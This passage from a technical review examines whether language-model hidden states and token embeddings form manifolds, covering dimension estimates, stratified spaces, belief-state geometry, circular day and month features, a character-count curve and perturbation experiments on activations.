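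Some of the rejections are probably not due to chance. Seven tokens across the four models have p-values below one in a million, including "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure" in Llemma and "psychotic" in Pythia. Chance would produce about 0.2 such tokens among 164,543. A manifold has to be regular at every point, so a few sound rejections are enough to show that a model's token embeddings don't form one, provided the p-values are accurate that far into the tail.

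Robinson and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on p-values. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but their dimension estimates vary widely between tokens. At the larger radius, the estimates for the middle half of Pythia's tokens range from 2 to 145. In GPT-2, the histogram of estimates has at least three peaks.

The larger estimates are weak evidence of dimension, however. A slope of 389 means that the count doubles when the radius grows by 0.18%, so the neighbours are all at almost the same distance. This also happens with unrelated random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the distances between independent Gaussian vectors vary by only about 1%. In Llemma, all three quartiles at the smaller radius are exactly 4,096, the ambient dimension, which suggests that the software capped them. The estimates at the larger radius are more credible because distances do vary in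 those neighbourhoods.

### Which tokens are irregular

Robinson and colleagues' summary of the irregular tokens doesn't fully match their own lists. They say GPT-2's can only appear at the start of a word, but only 45 of the 68 are labeled that way, and the rest include "uddled" and "otally". Interpreting the 45 would also require knowing the share of such tokens in the whole vocabulary. They describe Pythia's irregular tokens as nearly all word fragments or other short strings that mean little by themselves, though the list includes "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman".

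Robinson and colleagues also suggest that words with several meanings cause singularities. Their examples of tokens that violate the fibre bundle hypothesis include "affect" and "monitor", each of which can be a noun or a verb, and "aunder", which becomes "launder" when an "l" is added at the front. But the same list contains "Malaysian" and "Thankfully", and many English words have several meanings, so a few examples picked afterwards are weak evidence. A fair test would compare the rejection rates for ambiguous and unambiguous words of similar frequency.

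Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but their lists share no tokens, apart from a few Cyrillic ones that the tables don't spell out. Robinson and colleagues conclude that training affects each model's embeddings differently. But chance would give the same result, since two random lists of 33 and 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,016 would share 0.04 tokens on average.

They also predict that a prompt with an irregular token will get less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one, but they leave testing this to future work. The experiment would take little compute and would help show whether the listed tokens are special at all.

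### Curvature, density and true singularities

The test can reject even when the embeddings have no true singularity, such as a crossing or a sharp point. It counts only slope changes at radii below the reach, which is hard to estimate from data. Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. If the real reach is smaller, the embeddings could still lie on a smooth manifold that bends sharply or comes close to itself. They acknowledge this, so the hypothesis they reject is that the embeddings lie on a manifold with at least the chosen reach.

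The effect of curvature is visible in a formula that Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) use in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*. On a smooth n-dimensional manifold with scalar curvature S, the volume of a small ball is

v(r) = K rⁿ (1 − S r²/(6(n + 2)) + …),

where K is a constant. The slope on logarithmic axes is then approximately n − S r²/(3(n + 2)). If S is negative, as on a saddle, the slope rises with r although nothing is singular.

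Uneven density can do the same on a set with no curvature. Suppose tokens lie along a straight line, with one per unit of length up to a distance of 10 from a rare word and 20 per unit beyond that. The ball of radius 10 around the rare word holds 20 tokens, and the ball of radius 20 holds 420. The slope between them is ln 21/ln 2, or about 4.4, compared with 1 at smaller radii. A test that treated this rise as a change of dimension would reject both the manifold and fibre bundle hypotheses, even though the points lie on a line. The theorem behind the test allows density to vary smoothly, but its prediction holds for small radii, and a real token's nearest neighbours may be too far away for it to apply.

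### Whether context removes the singularities

Robinson and colleagues argue that context cannot persistently repair an irregular token, even though surrounding words usually settle what an ambiguous word means. Let T be the set on which the token embeddings lie, and T^w the set of all sequences of w embeddings. Their lemma states that if X is a manifold, Y is any topological space and X × Y is a manifold, then Y is a manifold. It follows that if T is not a manifold but T^(w−1) is, then T^w cannot be one. So at best, every other context length could give a manifold.

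The lemma is false as stated. In the 1950s, the topologist R. H. Bing constructed the "dogbone space", which is not a manifold although its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The error in the proof is calling the projection onto Y a submersion, which presupposes that Y is a smooth manifold.

A version for smooth submanifolds is true, and it is stronger than what Robinson and colleagues ask for. If T^w is a smooth submanifold of the space of embedding sequences for some w, then the map that sends each point near T^w to the nearest point of T^w is smooth and leaves every point of T^w in place. We can hold all but one of the embeddings in a sequence fixed, replace the remaining one with any vector close to it, apply the map, and read off only the vector at that position. This gives a smooth map that sends vectors near T into T and leaves every point of T in place. By a standard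 theorem, the image of such a map is a smooth submanifold, so T is a smooth submanifold. Therefore, if T has a crossing or a cusp, T^w is not a smooth submanifold for any w, with no exception for alternate lengths.

This repairs the mathematics but doesn't address context in the usual sense, because T^w consists of embeddings placed side by side, before any attention block has combined them. If a set has a crossing, a product of copies of that set is still singular. Robinson and colleagues have a second theorem on whether the layers then smooth out the crossing.

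### Whether singularities reach the output

The second theorem supposes that T lies inside a smooth "bounding manifold" of dimension d. The embeddings have ℓ coordinates, the context has w tokens, and one records m tokens of the response. If

m > 2wd/ℓ and w ≥ m,

then a generic transformer embeds T^w in the space of outputs. An embedding sends different inputs to different outputs and is continuous in both directions, so a crossing in T^w would still be a crossing in the outputs. It need not preserve distances, so a region that the test flagged only for its sharp curvature could come out gently curved.

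For GPT-2, ℓ is 768 and w is 1,024. At the larger radius, the median dimension is d = 14 and the bound is 37.3, so 38 response tokens are enough. At the smaller radius, the median is d = 389 and the bound is 1,037.3, so 1,038 tokens are needed, which is more than the context holds. Llemma also fails the conditions with its smaller-radius median, while Mistral and Pythia satisfy them with either median. In general, a suitable m exists if d is less than half of ℓ.

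The bounding manifold has to contain every token, so the median local dimension is too low a figure to use for d, since half of the tokens exceed it. Even the largest local dimension may be too small. Three perpendicular lines through one point are one-dimensional, but no smooth surface contains all three, because a surface has only two independent directions at each point. In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) found no piece of Llemma's embedding set with a dimension above 14, and doubled that figure to take d to be at most 28. Doubling is not always enough, since the three lines need a three-dimensional manifold, but in a model with 4,096 coordinates a much larger d would still meet the condition.

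The word "generic" is a more serious difficulty. The theorem rests on one that Robinson, Dey and Kushner prove in the space of all smooth functions from a window of vectors to the next vector. A property is generic if it holds on a residual set, which is the intersection of countably many open and dense sets of such functions, so every smooth function has functions with the property arbitrarily close to it. But transformers of a given design have finitely many adjustable weights, while the space of smooth functions is infinite-dimensional. A residual set can contain none of these transformers, just as the plane with one line removed is open and dense but contains no point of the line. A proof for transformers would have to show that a small change to the weights is enough to produce the property, and a proof for trained transformers would also have to account for which weights training produces.

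Two further gaps remain. The underlying theorem assumes that only the last token of the context varies, and the paper only asserts that the extension to w varying tokens follows easily from a larger bounding manifold. The theorem also assumes that the model takes each output vector as its next input. A language model instead draws one token from a finite vocabulary and feeds back that token's embedding, so its later outputs do not depend smoothly on the vector it computed.

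Robinson, Dey and Kushner examined real outputs by prompting Llemma with each of its 32,016 tokens in turn and estimating the probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each of 30 positions in the response. This gave 90 numbers per token, from which they computed local dimensions as before. The results agreed well with the larger-radius dimensions of the embeddings, with some bias towards the median of about 10, and tokens with very few neighbours in the embedding again received low estimates. Some of the geometry of the embeddings therefore survives in the responses. However, the changes of slope seen in the embeddings were not visible in the outputs, so the experiment does not confirm that singularities persist.

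### From static embeddings to later layers

The test examines token embeddings, which don't change with context. Defenders of the manifold hypothesis usually apply it to contextual hidden states. Mabrok, for example, proposes a smooth manifold at each layer. Rejecting the hypothesis for token embeddings doesn't settle whether it holds for contextual states.

If each layer acts on the whole-sequence state as a smooth and invertible map, singularities in the set of whole-sequence states pass from layer to layer unchanged. But the last-token state is only part of the whole-sequence state, and selecting a part can remove or create singularities, so later layers need to be tested separately. For example, projecting two crossing lines in a plane onto one of them removes the crossing, while projecting a smooth closed loop in three dimensions onto a plane can produce a figure of eight, which crosses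 itself.

The closest attempt seems to be by Curry and colleagues, but their transformer is not a language model. It plays a simple video game in which an agent collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. They recorded the representations of about 4,500 game images in the first of its two transformer blocks and counted neighbours using Robinson and colleagues' method. In four of the eight curves they plotted, the slope fell and then rose again, which is inconsistent with a fibre bundle. They read this from the plots and report no p-values.

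Their local dimensions ranged from 6 to 21 in four clusters. Each estimate comes from a slope fitted between the 50th and the 90th neighbour, and by a rough calculation, sampling error spreads it by about 16%. That could merge the clusters at 6–8 and 9–10, but it would not turn a dimension of 7 into one of 20. Images with many spotlights tended to have higher dimensions, which makes sense because it takes more numbers to describe the positions of several spotlights than of one.

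Curry and colleagues propose a stratified space as the alternative to a manifold. *Local Homology Transfer and Stratification Learning* (Bendich, Wang and Mukherjee, 2012) describes such a space as manifolds of different dimensions glued together. Examples include a thread tied to a solid ball and a line that pierces a plane. Some work uses the term more loosely for any union of manifolds, whether or not the pieces touch or differ in dimension. The tight clusters that Osman and colleagues found around each word suggest a union of this looser kind, with one piece per word.

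The stratified-space hypothesis may be too flexible. Curry and colleagues prove that a stratified space can produce any rising curve of log volume that has finitely many straight segments with whole-number slopes and levels off at the end. They present this as support for the method. But if a stratified space can match nearly any curve, matching the observed one is no evidence that the representations form a stratified space. The hypothesis needs limits, for instance on the number of pieces of the space and the reach of each, as the manifold hypothesis did before the work of Fefferman and colleagues.

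Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, modelled the last-layer states of language models as a union of pieces. They took 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news, and trained a network to sort the states into five groups. For each group they counted the principal components needed to explain 75% of the variance. The counts were 2, 16, 4, 16 and 13 in Llama 3.2 1B, and between 3 and 12 in a small DeepSeek model. Texts from the same source tended to share a group.

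The number of groups was fixed in advance, so the method would have divided even a single manifold into five pieces. Counts of principal components also measure linear dimension, which can differ between parts of a single curved surface if some parts bend more than others. As a second measure of complexity, Li and Sarwate gave the network seven components that describe a state with 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 or 32 building blocks, and the network learned how to weight them. Equal weights would have given an average of 20 building blocks. In RoBERTa, the averages for the five groups were between 19.5 and 20.7, so this measure barely distinguished the groups. In Llama, they ranged from 11.7 to 19.1, which is better evidence that some groups are simpler than others.

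*A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (Martinez, Tang and Lin, 2026) presents a method with firmer guarantees. It defines a stratified space as a union of smooth, closed manifolds. Each manifold has positive reach alone, but the union has reach zero wherever they cross. The manifolds must cross at a definite angle, so that they separate steadily on either side. The method trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. When a point lies slightly off a manifold, the network's correction points almost straight back towards it. The corrections around a point therefore span the directions perpendicular to the manifold, and the number of remaining directions is the local dimension.

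Martinez and colleagues prove that their estimates of the number of pieces and each piece's dimension become correct as the sample grows. Unlike Li and Sarwate, they don't fix the number of pieces beforehand, so their method could in principle find that hidden states form a single manifold. They have tried it on simulated data and on the motions of molecules. The guarantees hold if the data come from a union of smooth manifolds with the same amount of noise around every piece, but nobody knows whether a language model's hidden states meet that condition.

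## Models with known geometry and curved features in language models

Nobody can predict what shape a language model's hidden states should have, because nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences from a known process, for which theory predicts a shape that they can test. In pretrained language models, researchers have instead looked for curves that represent a single variable, such as the day of the week or the position in a line of text.

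### Belief states

A hidden Markov process has a hidden state that changes at random and emits a token at every step. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief state, and it contains everything in the past tokens that helps predict future ones. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues proposed that training a transformer on next-token prediction leads it to represent belief states.

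Their main test used a process called Mess3, with hidden states a, b and c and tokens A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. Let η be the row of three probabilities, and let T(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token x. After token x, the belief becomes

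η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

| Tokens so far | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The last row comes from updating the belief after A. The hidden state may have changed since then, so the probabilities become 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. Multiplying them by the chance of a B in each state gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, and dividing these by their sum gives the new belief.

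Because the three probabilities sum to one, all beliefs lie in a triangle, which is part of a plane. Within the triangle they form a fractal. After any token, the state with the same letter has a probability of at least 0.37, so there is a hole around the centre, where all three probabilities are equal. Each further A token shrinks the whole pattern, including the hole, towards the corner for state a. Repeated As therefore produce smaller and smaller holes near that corner, and no magnification makes the set look like a smooth curve or an unbroken piece of plane there. The beliefs therefore do not form a manifold, although their linear dimension is 2.

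Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on this process. They used linear regression to fit a map from final-layer states to beliefs. The mapped states reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. A map fitted to 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression sent every state to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals by itself.

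But Mess3 cannot show whether the model represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state a, so the next-token probabilities form a smaller copy of the same fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, in which different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Distances in the fitted representation matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

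No single layer represented the beliefs for this second process well. The regression worked only when the researchers joined the states from all layers into one long vector, so the belief was spread across the layers. The longer vector also gives the regression more coordinates to fit with, and the shuffling and hold-out controls don't address this because they concern Mess3.

### Several hidden processes at once

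A linear readout finds a plane that contains the beliefs, but it doesn't show how the states vary in the other 62 dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) measured the linear dimension of the whole final-layer state. They ran five independent processes and merged their outputs into one token with 432 possible values. The data doesn't label the five parts. Tracking the processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, but tracking each one separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10 and loses no information, because the processes are independent.

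Training reduced the number of directions that held 95% of the variance of the states from about 100 to 11. The theory predicts 10 if the model tracks the processes separately and 135 if it tracks them jointly. The main model had a width of 120, too narrow for the joint version, but models of width 480 gave similar results. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the five sets of states occupied nearly perpendicular planes.

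They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about the five processes, so tracking them separately loses information. The models' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training. They later expanded again with heavy noise, but stayed near ten dimensions with 20% noise. The low dimension therefore comes partly from a tendency of training, and not only from the data.

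Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the result to processes that respond to one another. In one experiment, N simulated agents pass messages around a ring. Tracking the agents jointly takes 9^N − 1 numbers, compared with 8N for tracking them separately. With three to five agents, the number of directions holding 95% of the variance was within one of the number for separate tracking. Joint tracking would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

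When Ehrlich and colleagues left the tokens of one of two agents out of the data, the exact belief state grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the observer's uncertainty about the hidden agent could no longer be separated from its uncertainty about the visible one. The trained models' representations also grew, from an average of 16 directions to 27. Ordinary text leaves out most of what its writers saw and thought, so a language model may need far more dimensions than the number of independent causes would suggest.

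*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a test closer to real language. The researchers planted a hidden variable with eight states in natural-looking text and trained a student model on that text. A linear map from the student's hidden states recovered a noisier version of an ideal observer's beliefs. After enough tokens, a control model that had seen the eight states equally often could also estimate which one was active. By then the ideal belief is close to certainty, so success at that stage is weak evidence that a model has learned how the states are arranged.

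### Circles for days and months

In pretrained models, researchers have to look for structure in the hidden states. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the states from one group at a time, and examined the principal components. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, one placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

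Engels and colleagues tested whether larger models use such circles to answer questions like "Which day comes two days after Monday?" In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they took the hidden state at the word "Monday", moved its position on the circle to another day, and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as substituting the whole state from a prompt about the other day.

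The experiment shows that later layers use the circle to identify the day named in the question, but not that the models find the answer by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as suits base-10 arithmetic, rather than every 12. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months.

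It is also unclear whether the circle is a continuous curve or just seven points. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the state slightly towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the arcs between days represent time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found little support for it:

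- Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.
- Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same length outside the plane of the ring, in a direction that separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours.
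- Prompts that were unsure between two days moved the state inwards, towards the centre of the ring, and not along the arc between the days.

In ordinary web text, the states for any one day were so widely scattered that they appeared to fill the arcs between the days. Gupta and colleagues then put each of the seven day names at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven states. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring, and seven separate clusters appeared. The earlier words had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

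The evidence therefore favours seven clusters over a continuous ring. Seven points have dimension zero, even if they lie on a circle. If the feature's strength also varies, the points become seven spokes, which have dimension one. Days are discrete, though, so the result may not extend to continuous variables such as colour.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) is the most detailed study of a curve in a language model. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width. The curve represents the number of characters in the current line, a variable with 150 values. To predict a line break, the model has to estimate this number, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. It receives only token numbers, which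 don't include the length of each token.

The researchers first found ten dictionary features that were active over overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. This suggested a curve, with each feature covering one stretch of it. They then wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 states for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages trace a twisting curve, and six principal components explain 95% of their variance. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1 and, at the 95% cut-off, linear dimension 6.

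These figures describe averages over many texts, not individual states. Averaging removes nearly everything that doesn't depend on the count, including the subject and the grammar. Even the count is imprecise in individual states, since classifiers trained to read it were typically off by about five characters.

A curve that bends through several dimensions makes two counts easier to compare. Suppose the current character count i sits at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and the line width k sits at 2k degrees. If an attention head turns the first point by 10 degrees, the dot product becomes cos(2(i + 5 − k)°), which is largest when five characters remain. If both counts lay along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to ik, which has no peak where i is close to k.

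Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that work much like this. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a head's query and key matrices transform them, the cosine reaches almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. Several heads use different offsets. Each head's output varies almost along a line, but their sum forms a two-dimensional curve that distinguishes numbers of remaining characters. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

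Interventions support this account. Removing the six directions of the counting curve made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed them elsewhere. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average state for 42 with the average state for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The counting heads also attended to some character pairs, such as "@@", and these pairs disrupted the prediction. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks a place where a line count might restart.

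### Why one variable produces a curve

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to patterns in which words occur together. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them. If each entry in a 12 × 12 table of these frequencies depends only on the gap between the months, the table's eigenvectors are waves around the year, cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12) for month m. The pair with k = 1 places the months on a circle, and the pairs with larger k add ripples. Simple word-embedding models build their vectors from the leading eigenvectors of such tables, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the table's symmetry determines the geometry of these vectors. They report that the predictions also match large language models.

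This explanation requires no continuous variable, because the waves exist for seven or twelve separate words, so it is compatible with a weekday ring with nothing between the days. The circle also remained after every sentence that mentions two months was removed. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to an underlying variable that controls the statistics. Time of year could be that variable, since it affects how often each month appears near words like "snow" and "harvest".

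The same mathematics explains the twists in the counting curve. Ideally, each count would have a vector similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, which would require about as many dimensions as there are counts. Gurnee and colleagues show that the best approximation in five or six dimensions is a rippled curve.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask when distances along such a curve match distances in the concept. They assume that each value z of a variable has its own unit vector φ(z), which changes continuously with z. The vectors then form a set with the same topology as the variable, so an interval gives a curve and a cycle gives a loop. They also assume that, for nearby values at distance d, the cosine between the vectors is some smooth function g(d²) that falls as d grows.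 The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, and g(0) = 1, so

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Distance along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the corresponding distance in the variable. The straight-line distance between far-apart points can be much shorter because the curve bends.

Modell and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century. The years lay in almost perfect order along a curve, but recent years were farther apart, so distances along the curve did not match the number of years between them. Those distances had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. The researchers chose this scale after the plain count of years did not fit, so it needs a test on new data. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the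 same comparison using plain circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97.

Their theory assumes the continuous correspondence and derives its consequences. Gupta and colleagues' results are evidence against applying this assumption to the arcs of the weekday ring. However, if the variable has only seven values, seven separate points satisfy the assumption trivially.

### How the dimensions of features add up

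A curve for one variable is compatible with hidden states that fill hundreds of directions. Engels and colleagues propose that a hidden state is a sum

h = Σ_i V_i f_i,

where f_i holds the few coordinates of feature i and the matrix V_i places them in the residual stream. Features outnumber dimensions, but only a few are active in any one text, and different features use nearly perpendicular directions.

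Suppose thirty features are active in a hidden state. Some are single directions with variable strength, which have one dimension, and others are rings with variable radius, which have two. If the features vary independently and their directions don't coincide, specifying the state takes one or two numbers per feature, so the possible states form a set of 30 to 60 dimensions, even though no feature has more than two.

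Linear dimensions also add. Thirty curves like the one for character counts would have a combined intrinsic dimension of 30 and a linear dimension of about 180. Other texts activate other features, so the set of all states would be a union of many such pieces, perhaps a stratified space. Together, the pieces could span the whole residual stream.

Experiments on small transformers trained on known processes confirm that the dimensions add. Five processes with two dimensions each gave a total of about ten. No one has made this count for a language model, and the figure of thirty is only an illustration. Estimates of intrinsic dimension for whole states mostly fall between 10 and 30. They are compatible with that figure but can't confirm it, because the estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions.

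Counting active dictionary vectors would not determine the manifold's dimension either. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an autoencoder can represent a manifold with either a small group of vectors that together span it or many vectors that each cover a small region. The ten character-count features cover a one-dimensional curve, so counting each feature as a dimension would give ten instead of one.

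The intrinsic dimensions of features add only when the features vary independently. For example, if a model represents the month, also representing the season adds no intrinsic dimension, because the month determines the season. Features can also combine in ways other than addition. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution of numbers, and found that the surface for both was not the sum of the curves for each. Such a surface still has only two intrinsic dimensions, but it can span more linear dimensions than the two curves do together.

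### One variable and the whole depth trajectory

The counting curve supports a limited version of claim 2, that states lie near a curved manifold of low intrinsic dimension. The curve appears in averages over texts in one early layer, and these averages show only the part of the state that depends on the count. Two states with the same count can differ in every other respect. Removing the curve affected line breaks and little else, so most of the model's predictions depend on other parts of the state.

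The state moves along the character-count curve from one token to the next as the line gets longer. A depth trajectory follows a single token, where the count is fixed, so the curve does not describe a path through the layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, heads in the first layer each write the count almost along a straight line, and their sum makes the curve. Heads in the second layer refine it, and later heads use it to write a different curve for the characters that remain. The layers therefore build several curves, in different directions, along one depth trajectory. Knowing all of these curves would determine only the part of the trajectory that concerns line breaks.

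## Experiments that move hidden states, and what their paths predict

To test claim 4, that only the part of a state on a low-dimensional set affects the output, researchers have to change a state, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs. Recorded states aren't enough, because a direction with little variance may still determine the next token. Researchers have run such tests by removing the character-count curve from Claude 3.5 Haiku and by reducing GPT-2's states to 256 directions per layer.

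### Plateaus around real states

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last-token states A and B of two prompts after the first layer. They ran the first prompt again with A + α(B − A) in place of A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final-layer state moved. In trained Qwen2 and OLMo models, the final-layer state hardly changed at first, jumped over a short range of α, and then hardly changed again. They call the flat stretches stable regions, though other researchers call them activation plateaus.

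Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, while the outputs of untrained models changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. For a few pairs of similar prompts, such as ones ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed at a steady rate. They take this to mean that the two states in each pair lie in the same region.

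The regions may separate words more than whole meanings, because only one attention block has acted on the state by this point and the first prompt's earlier tokens stay in place throughout. Normalisation also makes the change sharper in the middle of the path. On a straight path between two perpendicular states of equal length, the state's direction changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. This can't explain the whole jump, since untrained models normalise too, but it is a reason to rotate states at constant length instead, as later studies do.

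### Real directions and random ones

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that pushing hidden states towards other real states changed the output sooner than pushing them towards random ones. This is a difference of degree, whereas if only movement within the set of real states mattered, pushes towards other real states would change the output and most random pushes would not.

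The choice of random direction matters here. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that a step from x towards y is y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding y. It proposes using the difference between two other real states, and comparing this with random vectors that have the covariance of real states. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) made this comparison with infinitesimal pushes. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss changed faster along differences between real states than along random directions, even those with matching covariance, so covariance doesn't fully explain the extra sensitivity.

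Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for particular directions to which models are especially sensitive. They rotated last-token states at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and found the angle at which the second-to-last layer's state had moved by a set amount. They measured this angle for two directions separately (α₁ and α₂) and for mixtures with weights cos φ and sin φ (α), and then fitted the exponent p in

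(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

At p = 2, mixtures of directions work as well as pure directions after adjusting for the directions' different strengths. At higher p, a mixture has to move the hidden state farther to have the same effect.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active autoencoder dictionary vectors | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
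| Vectors optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", held in five other models. The effect is small, since with an exponent of 2.42, an even mixture of two equally strong directions has to go only about 6% farther than either direction alone. A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary experiments a search for high exponents found directions that did not behave like features.

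If the output depended only on how far a push moved the state within one flat subspace, the exponent would be 2 for every pair. The higher values fit a theory in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and suppresses the interference between them. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus could instead arise because layers return slightly displaced states to a manifold.

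### Statistical copies of real states

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, gave models hidden states that no text had produced. They made some by shuffling each coordinate separately among real states, and drew others from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real states. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, most layers lengthened real states moderately, while many layers shortened the artificial ones. At the best layer of each model, the change in length alone separated real from Gaussian states with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

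Estimates of intrinsic dimension could not distinguish a curved manifold from an uneven flat cloud. This experiment rules out the simplest such cloud, a Gaussian, provided the researchers had enough states to estimate the covariance well. If the real states were Gaussian, Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance would behave like them. The states could still form separate clusters.

Finlayson and colleagues also moved states around circles centred on the origin and measured how fast the output changed per degree. It changed slowly near real states. On circles through two real states, it changed slowly near each one and quickly in between, but circles through two artificial states generally had no such fast region between them. The researchers call the slow regions attracting basins. In some of these tests, they removed all context except a start marker, so attention to undisturbed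 earlier tokens can't have been pulling the state back. Such attention could have done so when Fernando and Guitchounts moved states around a principal-component plane.

"Attracting" may still be too strong a word, because the speeds are relative. If the output moves three units per unit of input near a real state and ten units elsewhere, the area around the real state counts as a basin even though nearby states move apart. The barriers also suggest many separate basins rather than one connected surface that attracts states from all sides. Finlayson and colleagues expect that states of the same token in slightly different contexts may occupy a low-dimensional manifold, but they did not study such states.

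One experiment tested whether basins help with steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. In Llama 3.1 8B, it added the difference between average Chinese and average English states to English text and checked whether the next token was Chinese. On 10,000 tokens of unfamiliar web text, 18.7% of next tokens were clearly not Chinese when the vector's strength was untuned. Using a single tuned strength for every state reduced this to 8.2%. Choosing each state's strength so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin reduced it to 6.6%, while the best possible strength for each state would have given 3.9%. The basins therefore provide some information about where to move a state, though most of the improvement came from ordinary tuning.

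### Directions sorted around the prediction

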